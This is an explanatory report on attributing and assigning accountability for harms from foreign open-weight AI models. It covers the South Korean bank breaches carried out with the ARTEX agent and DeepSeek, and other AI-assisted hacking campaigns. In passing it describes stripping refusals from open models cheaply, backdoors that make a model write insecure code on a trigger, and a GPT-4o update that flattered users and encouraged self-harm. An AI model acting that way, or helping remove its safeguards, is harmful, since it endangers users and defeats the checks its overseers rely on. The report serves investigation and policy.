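# Attribution and accountability when foreign-developed open AI models cause domestic harm

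## What open release changes about responsibility

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a large language model has billions of them. Together with a fairly short program that combines them, they determine what the model produces from any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on a laptop or a rented server without any contact with the company that trained it.

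With ChatGPT, by contrast, a user's text travels to OpenAI's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Specialists call such a model closed-weight because the weights stay with the company. "Open-weight" is a looser label than "open-source", which in its strict sense requires the developer to publish information about training as well. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a statistical survey of open language models, counts any model with downloadable weights, whatever its licence. For someone harmed by a model, the download matters more than the licence, because a clause that forbids fraud does not stop the file from running.

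If a closed-weight model helps someone commit a crime, the police know whom to ask about it. The developer of an open-weight model may know nothing about how it was used, and a foreign developer, meaning one based outside the victim's country, may also be beyond the reach of the victim's courts. Most recent disputes concern Chinese models, but an American model that causes harm in Brazil raises the same difficulties.

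### What the developer gives up

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a company that keeps its weights private fully controls access to its model. It can filter inputs and outputs and enforce rules of use. It can also log each request under an account, often linked to a payment card, and a court can order it to hand over those logs. A developer that publishes its weights has no such logs for copies run elsewhere. Any record of that use would be on the machine of the person who ran the model.

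The developer also loses the power to ban an account. In 2024 OpenAI told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI said this would have been impossible had the weights been public, since the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* points out, however, that these hackers used closed models, so adversaries may prefer closed models even when open ones are available.

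Developers also lose the ability to recall an open model or force users to update it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A developer can take down its own download page, which slows the spread, but other people's copies remain. The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found 3,471 models on the hosting site Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other users had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average, so most versions would still be available if the originals were deleted.

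The developer of an open model still controls everything before release: the training data, the safeguards inside the weights, the tests, and the decision to publish at all. After release, users can easily switch off a filter that runs alongside the model. Refusals can be trained into the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that current methods of protecting them can be undone in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Any case against the developer will therefore depend mostly on what it knew and did before the release date.

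Developers that publish a model's weights do not always lose all control over its use, because many also sell access to it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, was in talks in August 2026 with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue from its open-weight model Kimi K3 on their clouds. The unsettled terms included data access and usage auditing. An investigator who knows only that someone used Kimi K3 has to find out whether any logs exist and, if so, whether Moonshot or an American cloud company holds them.

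### The chain of actors

Several parties usually stand between a developer and a victim, and each controls something different.

| Actor | Who it is | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The organisation that trained and released the model | Training data, built-in safeguards, testing, licence, the decision to release |
| Downstream modifier | Anyone who alters a released model, for example by further training or by merging it with another | What the new version adds or removes, and the name it carries |
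| Host | A company that stores models for download or runs them for others | Which files stay up, who may upload; if it runs the model, also logs and account bans |
| Toolmaker | The maker of software built around a model, such as a program that lets it send messages or run code | What the model can act on, and which model the tool uses by default |
| Deployer | A person or company that puts a model to use in a product, service or operation | The choice of model, its purpose, and the checks on its output |
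| User | The person who gives the model its instructions | The request, and what happens to the answer |
| States | The home states of the parties above, and the victim's state | Laws, police powers, sanctions, cooperation with foreign investigators |

An AI model is easy to confuse with the hacking tool that uses it. The US House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model supplied the reasoning, and the tool used it to act against a network.

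People who modify models have become more important. Hugging Face (2026) reports that developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Many of these developers compress models to run on smaller machines or adapt them to a particular task. Casper and colleagues point out that a model can pass through many such stages, often in different jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. Each person who modifies the model also has a chance to introduce harmful behaviour.

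One organisation can fill several of these roles. A company that retrains a downloaded model and puts the result in its own app is a modifier, a toolmaker and a deployer at once.

### How widely foreign open models are used

Chinese developers lead this market. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American and 163 million for European ones. The Chinese total passed the American one only in late July 2025. Hugging Face put the Chinese share of its downloads over the past year at 41%. Downloads have since grown fast. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from China's trade promotion council, reports that Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in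 2026 by mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

Download counts measure popularity, but they are weak evidence of use in any one country. Hugging Face counts any request for a model file as a download. Automated testing systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company can fetch a model once and then serve millions of customers from its own copy. Sources also differ on what Alibaba's announced figure of 3 billion downloads covers. Fortune (2026) presented it as a six-month total and CCPIT as a cumulative total across all platforms, which is the more cautious reading.

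Other measures also show Chinese models accounting for most open-model use, though each covers only part of the field. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the text processed by leading open models in January 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) attributes 60.5% of open-weight use to Chinese models among research papers that use a single model family. American businesses are at an earlier stage of adoption. Nolan cites data from the spending-management company Ramp showing that 6.1% of its customers that pay for AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. That figure excludes companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines, which are the hardest to detect.

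On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Its main finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the three case studies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on the infrastructure of US-based providers, and one assistant built on them handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so outsiders could not have learned of the use from an invoice or contract. Anysphere, which makes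 the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot, and the public found out only because an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

The report argues for policies, including rules on disclosing where models come from, and three companies are too few to establish how common the practice is. Even so, the committees had to use document requests and briefings to learn which models these well-known companies were running, and a fraud gang would not have answered such requests.

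Counts of modified models have a similar gap. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face figure of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Such counts generally rely on a label naming the parent model, which an uploader with something to hide can leave off. 10a Labs traced 57% of the modified models in its collection to Western originals, mostly Meta's Llama, so the issue is not limited to Chinese models.

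### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company in country A trains a chat model that refuses to write fraudulent messages, and publishes the weights. An anonymous person removes the refusals and uploads the result, under a new name, to a hosting site in country B. A gang in country C downloads this version, runs it on its own computers and connects it to an ordinary messaging program. For several weeks the model writes to thousands of people in country D, posing as their bank, and some of them transfer their savings to accounts the gang controls.

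The evidence, like the actors, is scattered. The developer in A has its training and test records but no evidence about the gang. The host in B has an email address and perhaps a network address for the uploader, either of which may be false. The gang has the prompts and the copy of the model it used. Country D has the victims, the messages and the start of a money trail, but the people it might want to question are in other countries.

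The authorities need to know which model wrote the messages, who used it, and who must answer for the losses. Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. Bank records could lead police to the gang while the model remains unknown, which might not matter to a prosecutor, since the fraud is a crime whatever software wrote the messages. Analysts could also match the messages to the model from country A and still have no suspect. Even if both the model and the gang were identified, whether the developer, the uploader or the host owes the victims anything would depend on what duties the law places on each of them and what each could have foreseen. Attribution means identifying the model and the user, and it is a reasoned judgment with a stated level of confidence. Accountability means making an identified party answer for the harm through damages, regulation, criminal law or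 state action.

### Misuse, defects and planted behaviour

The case above is one of misuse, because a third party used the model for a purpose its developer had tried to prevent. Real examples are common. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In misuse the user is the main wrongdoer, so anyone bringing a claim against the developer has to argue that it made the misuse too easy. The cost of removing safeguards is relevant to that argument. Bot Mutiny reports a $4,400 estimate, from the House investigation, for the cost of cutting the refusal rate of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

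A defect in a model can cause harm that nobody intended. If a bank in country D used the same model to answer customers and the model gave them false information about their accounts, the dispute would resemble one over a faulty product, and it would raise questions about both the bank's testing and the developer's.

The gravest possibility is that someone deliberately trains the model to act harmfully under chosen conditions, for instance to write insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears. Engineers call this a backdoor. The culprit could be the developer, a state that pressured the developer, or someone who later modified the model.

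A defect and a planted behaviour can look the same in a model's outputs, because the difference is what somebody intended. The House investigation cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The outputs alone cannot show whether this was sabotage or a side effect of training the models to avoid those topics.

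### How much proof is enough

The proof required depends on what the accuser wants to do. To convict a member of the gang in a common-law country, prosecutors must prove every element of the offence, including identity and intent, beyond reasonable doubt. A victim who sues for damages in England or the United States generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Some American claims, often including fraud, need "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between those two. A German civil judge must be convinced that the claim is true, which is a stricter test than finding it more likely than not. If the evidence put the chance that the gang used country A's model at 70%, an English civil judge who accepted that figure could treat the point as proved, but a criminal court could not.

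American intelligence analysts assign high, moderate or low confidence to a judgment based on the quality of their sources and reasoning, and state separately how likely the event is. High confidence does not mean certainty, and it may rest on intercepted messages that the agency will never show to a court. Governments have no fixed threshold of evidence for political decisions such as expelling diplomats or publicly naming another state. They weigh the evidence together with their alliances, the risk of retaliation and the embarrassment of being wrong. Country D might therefore publicly accuse the gang's home state but be unable to win a lawsuit with the evidence it is willing to disclose.

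The evidence investigators start with also affects what they can establish. A network intrusion leaves traces such as server logs, malicious code and network addresses, which analysts compare with the habits of known attackers. If investigators have only a piece of content, such as a message or a cloned voice, they can look for a watermark (a hidden statistical signal that some models put in their output) or a provenance record (signed information about how a file was made). If they have a suspect model, they can test whether its weights or behaviour suggest that it was derived from a known one. In the hypothetical case, country D starts with messages and payment records. It can also download the uploader's version from the site in country B, as anyone can, and compare it with the original from country A. Connecting that file to the gang is harder, and probably requires the gang's computers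 or traces the gang left behind.

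## Identifying the model and the attacker from traces of an attack

Hackers who use AI models often leave records, because the software that connects a model to a network saves settings, instructions and conversations. After a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike took about a week to name the models involved, mainly by reading files the attacker had left on publicly accessible servers. Nobody has publicly established who the attacker was, and no arrest has been reported.

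### Where a model leaves traces

A hacking tool that uses an AI model keeps a configuration file with the model's name, the network address of the model's host and usually an access key. The key works like a password and identifies the account the host charges.

The configuration file shows which model the attacker requested, but the attacker may have received a different one. A reseller can advertise an expensive model and send the requests to a cheaper one, and someone who runs a model at home can rename its file.

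Many programs also save each session, including the user's instructions, the model's answers and the commands that followed. Some keep "memory" files, which carry notes from one session to the next. These records can be more informative than the attack code because the instructions are in the attacker's own words, while the style of any code or phishing emails written by a model is largely the model's.

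Finding Claude Code on a server does not establish that the attacker used a Claude model. Claude Code, a program made by the American company Anthropic, lets a model write and run code on a user's computer. It normally uses Anthropic's Claude models, but users can connect it to another company's model.

Some malicious programs contact a model from the victim's computer, so they have to contain the prompt and the access key. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described one called LameHug, which sent requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. The model's name was in the code, and investigators could ask Hugging Face about the account behind each key. A month later the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware (software that locks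 files so that attackers can demand payment) that relied on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. ESET could identify the model from the code, but not who had written the program. It turned out that New York University researchers had written it to show that such a program was possible.

A company that runs the model for the attacker can see more than any outsider, because the attacker's messages pass through its servers. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate intrusions. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic AI for Hacking... 80% of Attack 'Automated'* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on how little the human operators had to type. Their messages included "yes", "continue" and "thanks for this information".

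Resellers make such records harder to use. They buy access to models and resell it, sometimes to customers in countries the developer does not serve. The developer sees the reseller's account, but only the reseller knows who the customer was. An investigator may need records from both, possibly in different countries, and the reseller may have kept very few.

If the attacker runs the model on their own machine, the outside records disappear.

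| Trace | What it can reveal | If the model runs on the attacker's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Which model the attacker selected, and where it ran | Survives, but only on that machine |
| Saved sessions and memory files | Instructions, language, working hours, sometimes personal details | Survive, but only on that machine |
| Prompt inside malware | The task, and sometimes the model's name | Survives if the malware itself contacts the model |
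| Access key inside malware | The account that paid for the model | Vanishes, since there is no outside account |
| Host's records | Account, payment, network address, often the prompts | Vanish |
| Reseller's records | The customer behind the reseller's account | Vanish |

An attacker who rents a server to run the model leaves somewhat more evidence than one who uses their own hardware. The server company has billing details and may be able to preserve a copy of the disk, although it would not normally log the prompts.

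Some attackers already run models without outside hosts. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) reports that Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group, runs language models offline. The South Korean security firm Genians found evidence of these local systems, so a model run offline can still be discovered. But without an outside host, investigators have to seize the attacker's machine, break into it or find it left exposed. If they recover a copy of the model, lineage tests may show which published model it came from.

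### How analysts identify an attacker

Once investigators know which model was used, they still have to find out who used it. They can draw on decades of experience with ordinary cyberattacks. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, gives the standard account of the method. Rid and Buchanan described attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, and objected to the idea that it is a technical problem that is either soluble or not.

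On the tactical level, technicians identify the programs and network addresses used in the intrusion and trace its route through the victim's systems. On the operational level, analysts ask what the attacker was after, how much skill and money the operation took, and whether it resembles earlier attacks. On the strategic level, officials decide who was responsible and why, using political context and, often, secret intelligence. The findings at each level can be checked against the others. For example, if the malware points to a group that has never shown interest in the victim's industry, the technicians should look again. Rid and Buchanan also count communication as part of attribution, because publishing details lets outsiders test the conclusion and add their own evidence.

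The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a shorter guide in 2018, advising analysts to compare the attacker's habits, infrastructure, malware and apparent intent with what they know of existing groups, and to consult outside sources such as security companies. The Office also observed that almost all successful attributions have come from attackers' mistakes. The open folders in the Korean case fit that pattern.

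The guide defines confidence levels in terms that resemble legal standards of proof. High confidence means that the evidence supports the conclusion beyond reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way but important information is missing. But the analysts who apply these terms face no cross-examination. Security companies use the same terms without a common standard, so a company's "moderate confidence" may be stronger or weaker than an intelligence agency's.

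AI models weaken some of the evidence this method depends on. Analysts have long looked for clumsy translations, characteristic coding habits and comments in a particular language. A model can write fluent text in dozens of languages, and it can write code in a style that thousands of other users share. It can also let a small group attack on a scale that once suggested a large, well-funded one.

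### False flags

An attacker can also plant evidence that points to someone else, which investigators call a false flag. In February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware known as Olympic Destroyer knocked out the Games' website, wireless internet and other systems. Researchers soon found similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups, and companies suspected different culprits.

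The most persuasive clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program of the tools used to build it. In one sample of Olympic Destroyer, this record was identical to the one in earlier malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the record indicated older tools than the program's code required, which showed that somebody had copied it from the Lazarus malware.

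In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. The British government said the same day that the GRU had disguised itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

The forgery failed because the attacker overlooked something that contradicted it. Faking the traces of an AI model would take less skill. An attacker can choose a Chinese model, translate the prompts into Chinese and leave both where investigators will find them. Keeping the deception consistent across hundreds of saved sessions, typing errors and working days would be harder, so a long record is better evidence than a single file.

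### Accusing a state in public

Governments increasingly make public accusations together. The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017 and disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. In December the United States publicly blamed North Korea, with support from Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. NotPetya appeared in June 2017, mainly in Ukraine. It posed as ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files. Britain, the United States and several allies attributed it to the Russian military in February 2018. A joint accusation is more credible if each country has examined the evidence itself, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether an ally did so or trusted its partner.

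The two cases also differ in how much evidence the accusers published. The White House statement on NotPetya was a few sentences long and contained no technical evidence. On WannaCry, the US Justice Department later released a 179-page criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, which traced connections between email accounts, network addresses and shared code. Park has never stood trial, but the complaint gave independent researchers evidence to check.

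States disagree about whether they owe the public such evidence. In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations recommended that accusations against states "should be substantiated". Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, argued in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to disclose the information behind an attribution. States also have a practical reason for secrecy, because the best evidence may come from a spy or an intercepted conversation, and publishing it would end their access to the source.

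In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argued instead that international law should require an accusing state to release enough evidence for others to cross-check its claim. Otherwise, nobody can show when a government has made a mistake or accused a rival for political reasons. After the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many security specialists considered its published evidence too thin. Private companies get the same criticism. Researchers complained that Anthropic's November 2025 announcement contained no technical indicators they could compare with their own data.

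An independent body might settle such doubts. Microsoft proposed one in 2017, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. *Stateless Attribution*, published the same year by John Davis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recommended a consortium of technical and policy experts without any government members. Excluding governments would make the findings more credible to countries that distrust the United States or China. But the consortium would lack intelligence that only governments have, and could not compel a host or reseller to hand over records. No such body with broad international backing exists, so victims rely on national police, intelligence agencies and private security companies.

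### The South Korean bank breaches

The attacks on South Korean financial institutions came to light on 30 September 2026. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) reported seven affected firms and more than 67,000 affected people by 5 October. A day later, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) put the number of people at at least 68,000. *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions at least nine banks, but that figure includes all reported targets, whether or not they lost data.

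Two lenders accounted for nearly all the people affected. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers and Yegaram Savings Bank about 40,000. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The information taken from Shinhan included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, which are useful to fraudsters. The country's financial regulator warned customers to expect phishing and loan scams.

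CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* on 7 October. ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, in which an organisation allows someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses. ARTEX's Chinese developer released it in 2026 on the code-sharing site GitHub. The program contains no language model, so the user connects it to one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

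Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that CrowdStrike researchers linked all the attacks to one network address. It hosted a copy of ARTEX and an open directory, a folder that anyone on the internet could browse. A document in the folder contained Chinese-language instructions for an AI model and mentioned another address, in Hong Kong. The server at that address had more open directories, with ARTEX configuration files, Claude Code session histories and memory files.

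CrowdStrike concluded from these files that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and xAI's Grok 4.6 in additional Claude Code sessions. Many news reports said the attacker used Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) points out that at least some of the Claude Code sessions apparently ran on GLM and Grok, and that the published account does not identify the model used in the others.

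Bot Mutiny also quotes CrowdStrike's statement that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek via the likely LLM API proxy/reseller" xcai. CrowdStrike is therefore unsure both whether the attacker went through xcai and whether xcai is a reseller. If it is right on both points, the attacker used a model running on someone else's computers, and the attack did not depend on anyone downloading open weights. The reseller or the company behind it may have account details, payment records and perhaps prompts. No public source indicates whether South Korean police have requested or received these records.

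Financial authorities had found 33 IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) by 6 October and linked them to at least 12 countries, including Japan, the United States, Thailand and Vietnam. Two days later the police put the number at 28, and Lee reports that most of these were used to hide the attacker's real location. The police warned that an IP address alone cannot establish where someone is, because attackers can route their traffic through other people's machines. The addresses are more useful for connecting one attack with another, which is how CrowdStrike used them.

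In one saved session, the user asked for help writing a security researcher's résumé that listed the results of the hacking as an achievement. The request gave an age of 26, a degree from South China University of Technology, a location in Maoming, Guangdong province, and a Telegram username. But the user had earlier entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. Reuters called a phone number listed in CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*).

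A résumé plausibly contains true personal details, since the writer presumably wants a job or a reputation. The Telegram username offers some support, because CrowdStrike found it in other hacking activity, including a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform. But a username can identify an online persona without identifying the person behind it. The user may have lied to an employer about their age, borrowed someone else's biography or planted a false trail. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike considered the details probably the attacker's but not enough to identify anyone definitively.

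CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably after money. According to Coker, the user asked Claude for help finding Telegram groups that trade in Korean data. But Bot Mutiny cites a report by the news site BleepingComputer that the files revealed no specific plan for making money. An opportunist who stole the data and then looked for a buyer would fit both accounts.

The evidence gets weaker at each step from identifying the tool to identifying the person. CrowdStrike graded only some of its conclusions, and the other grades in this table are based on the public evidence.

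| Inference | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker used ARTEX | A running copy and configuration files on the attacker's servers | High |
| DeepSeek v4.1-flash was the main model | Configuration files, though a reseller could have substituted another model | Moderate to high |
| The attacker reached DeepSeek through xcai | CrowdStrike's doubly hedged statement | Low to moderate |
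| One person or group carried out the attacks | A shared network address | Moderate; police were still considering both an individual and an organisation |
| The attacker speaks Chinese | Prompts in Chinese, a Chinese tool | Moderate, by CrowdStrike's assessment |
| The attacker wanted money | Questions about where to sell Korean data | Moderate at most |
| The attacker is a 26-year-old from Guangdong | One résumé with inconsistent ages | Low |
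| The Chinese state was involved | None published | No basis for a finding |

South Korea's police opened a formal investigation on 6 October with 28 investigators. Three days later they expanded the team to 43, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation (Jhoo, 2026, *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*). The authorities had not identified a suspect when CrowdStrike's findings appeared, and they have not publicly identified one since. Parliament meanwhile summoned the heads of five large banks to answer questions about their security.

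Past cases give little reason to expect investigators to identify an attacker quickly. The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) cites official data on 18 suspected overseas attacks against South Korean financial companies since 2024, in 16 of which the attacker remains unidentified. The ransomware groups GUNRA and INC Ransom carried out the other two, and ransomware groups generally have to announce themselves to collect a ransom. Even in those two cases, identifying the attacker means knowing a group's name, which may not lead investigators to anyone they can arrest.

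On 8 October ARTEX's developer, who uses the name Autumn-27 on GitHub, announced that the project would become closed-source because of misuse, with no more public versions or maintenance. The developer said the tool was meant to help organisations test their security, opposed illegal use of it and denied any responsibility for unlawful conduct. The GitHub page then disappeared.

The withdrawal did not stop people from using ARTEX. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about its misuse, and 송 (2026), in *FBI, AI 해킹도구 ARTEX 악용 경보…저장소 내려도 포크·상용판이 계속 돈다*, reports that other people's copies and a commercial version were still running. The article also reports more than 1,600 exposed consoles, the control panels from which users run the tool. Each could belong to a criminal, a spy, a student or a legitimate tester, so finding that ARTEX was used in an attack does little to narrow the list of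 suspects.

On the day of the withdrawal, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that the ministry was not familiar with the case and that China consistently opposes and combats hacking. She neither confirmed nor disputed CrowdStrike's findings, and she did not commit China to helping the South Korean police.

### Two other campaigns

Nine days after the developer withdrew ARTEX, CrowdStrike saw it in use by a group that the company has followed since 2021 (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for groups it connects with China, so the name is itself an attribution. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms among the targets. CrowdStrike confirmed that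 the attackers had become active inside the networks of nine organisations.

Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) describes attackers who, as in the Korean case, exposed their own records. The server controlling ARTEX was intermittently open to outsiders, which let CrowdStrike recover transcripts of the agents' work. These contained instructions in Chinese, labelled as coming from a human and stamped with China Standard Time. DeepSeek was the main model, but CrowdStrike could not identify a second, commercial model the group used. Even direct access to an attacker's files may therefore be insufficient to identify every model involved.

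CrowdStrike has stronger evidence for naming a group here than in the Korean case, and little of it comes from ARTEX or DeepSeek. The attackers installed BLOODALCHEMY, a hidden access program derived from ShadowPad, which several China-linked groups have used before. Their targets also resemble Vapor Panda's longtime targets. In Rid and Buchanan's terms, the tactical and operational evidence agree. The evidence still has weaknesses, because groups share malware and a computer's owner can set its clock to any time. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks, and neither its report nor BleepingComputer's cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

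Investigators of an earlier campaign, from June 2026, reached a more cautious conclusion. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), a report by the security company Hunt.io, describes a search for servers that shared a technical feature with those running a known piece of malware. The search found 13 servers in Hong Kong. One had an open directory with 2,431 files, including stolen data, copies of login pages and logs of the attackers' AI sessions. The files documented successful intrusions into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and into two companies in Taiwan.

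Hunt.io describes the work as split between two models, with Claude Code carrying out the commands and DeepSeek-v4-pro doing the reasoning. Its logs could also fit a simpler arrangement in which DeepSeek was the only model and Claude Code was only the program that ran the commands. In that case, Anthropic might have no record of the prompts, which matters to an investigator deciding which company to approach.

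Hunt.io found notes in Simplified Chinese, servers grouped in Hong Kong and targets that matched what it regards as Chinese intelligence priorities. It called this "consistent with" activity by a China-based attacker but declined to name a group. It also declined to call its malware samples a version of the known program, because it had not confirmed a match in the code.

The files from June also contained a potentially misleading clue about location. Three of the servers ran a publicly available scanning tool and presented a digital certificate that listed their location as Shanghai. Hunt.io recognised this as the tool's default certificate, which comes with every installation and lists Shanghai wherever the user is, unless they change the settings.

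### What a model's nationality can tell investigators

Chinese models account for most of the open-model use that Lambert and Brand measured, so a criminal in any country may well choose one. The use of a Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the user is Chinese.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how weak. To update a suspicion, an investigator multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is true divided by its probability if it is false:

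posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | Chinese attacker) ÷ P(evidence | other attacker)

Suppose that, among attackers who use open models, 90% of Chinese attackers and 60% of others choose a Chinese model. Chinese attackers are then 1.5 times as likely to choose one, so an investigator who began with a 50% estimate that the attacker was Chinese would raise it only to 60%. Now suppose that 80% of Chinese attackers and only 4% of others write their prompts in fluent Chinese. That ratio is 20, which would raise the same 50% estimate to about 95%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the language of the prompts is stronger evidence of who the attacker is than the model's origin is.

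The investigator should not simply multiply the two ratios. Someone who reads Chinese is more likely to pick a tool made by Chinese developers, so the prompts and the tool are partly the same evidence. Lee reports that CrowdStrike relied on both when it judged the Korean attacker to be a Chinese speaker. Many Chinese speakers live in Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere, and an attacker can fake the language with a translation program.

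Known cases include mismatches between an attacker's suspected nationality and the origin of the model used. CERT-UA linked LameHug, which used a Chinese model, to a Russian group. Anthropic found what it considered a Chinese state group using an American model. In the Korean case, the attacker combined Chinese models with an American model and American software. Anyone inferring the attacker's nationality from those products would have to explain why only the Chinese ones count as evidence.

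Connecting the attacker to a government takes further evidence. A Chinese citizen in Guangdong who robs a bank's database may be an ordinary criminal, and the suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform would be odd for someone working for Beijing. Investigators therefore look for orders, salaries, an office in a government building or access to tools that only a government agency has. Attribution under international law is a separate question, which generally depends on whether the state instructed or controlled the attacker. The developer's nationality is even weaker evidence of a state's involvement, since DeepSeek could be unaware of both the bank attacker and Vapor Panda.

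These distinctions tend to disappear as a finding passes from one publication to another. CrowdStrike described Vapor Panda as a China-based adversary, while The Hacker News opened its article with "Chinese state-sponsored threat actors". Hunt.io would not name a group, but the security company Deepwatch labelled its summary of the campaign "Chinese State-Sponsored". In the bank case, a Reuters report in The Straits Times said on 8 October that the suspect "may be" a 26-year-old in Guangdong. The next day, the same newspaper carried another Reuters report that said CrowdStrike had found this "most likely". CrowdStrike had published no new evidence in between.

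## Checking content for watermarks and provenance records

When investigators have no server to search, they can check the message, cloned voice or fake photograph itself for a hidden watermark or a signed provenance record. These are present only if a developer or toolmaker added them, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can often leave them out.

### How a text watermark works

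A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program running the model turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. Several tokens would often do equally well, and a watermark influences which of them is drawn.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known method in 2023. It has three steps:

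1. The developer chooses a secret key.
2. Before each new word, the program combines the key with the preceding word and uses the result to mark a share γ of the vocabulary as "green". The choice looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
3. The program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green word and then draws a word as usual.

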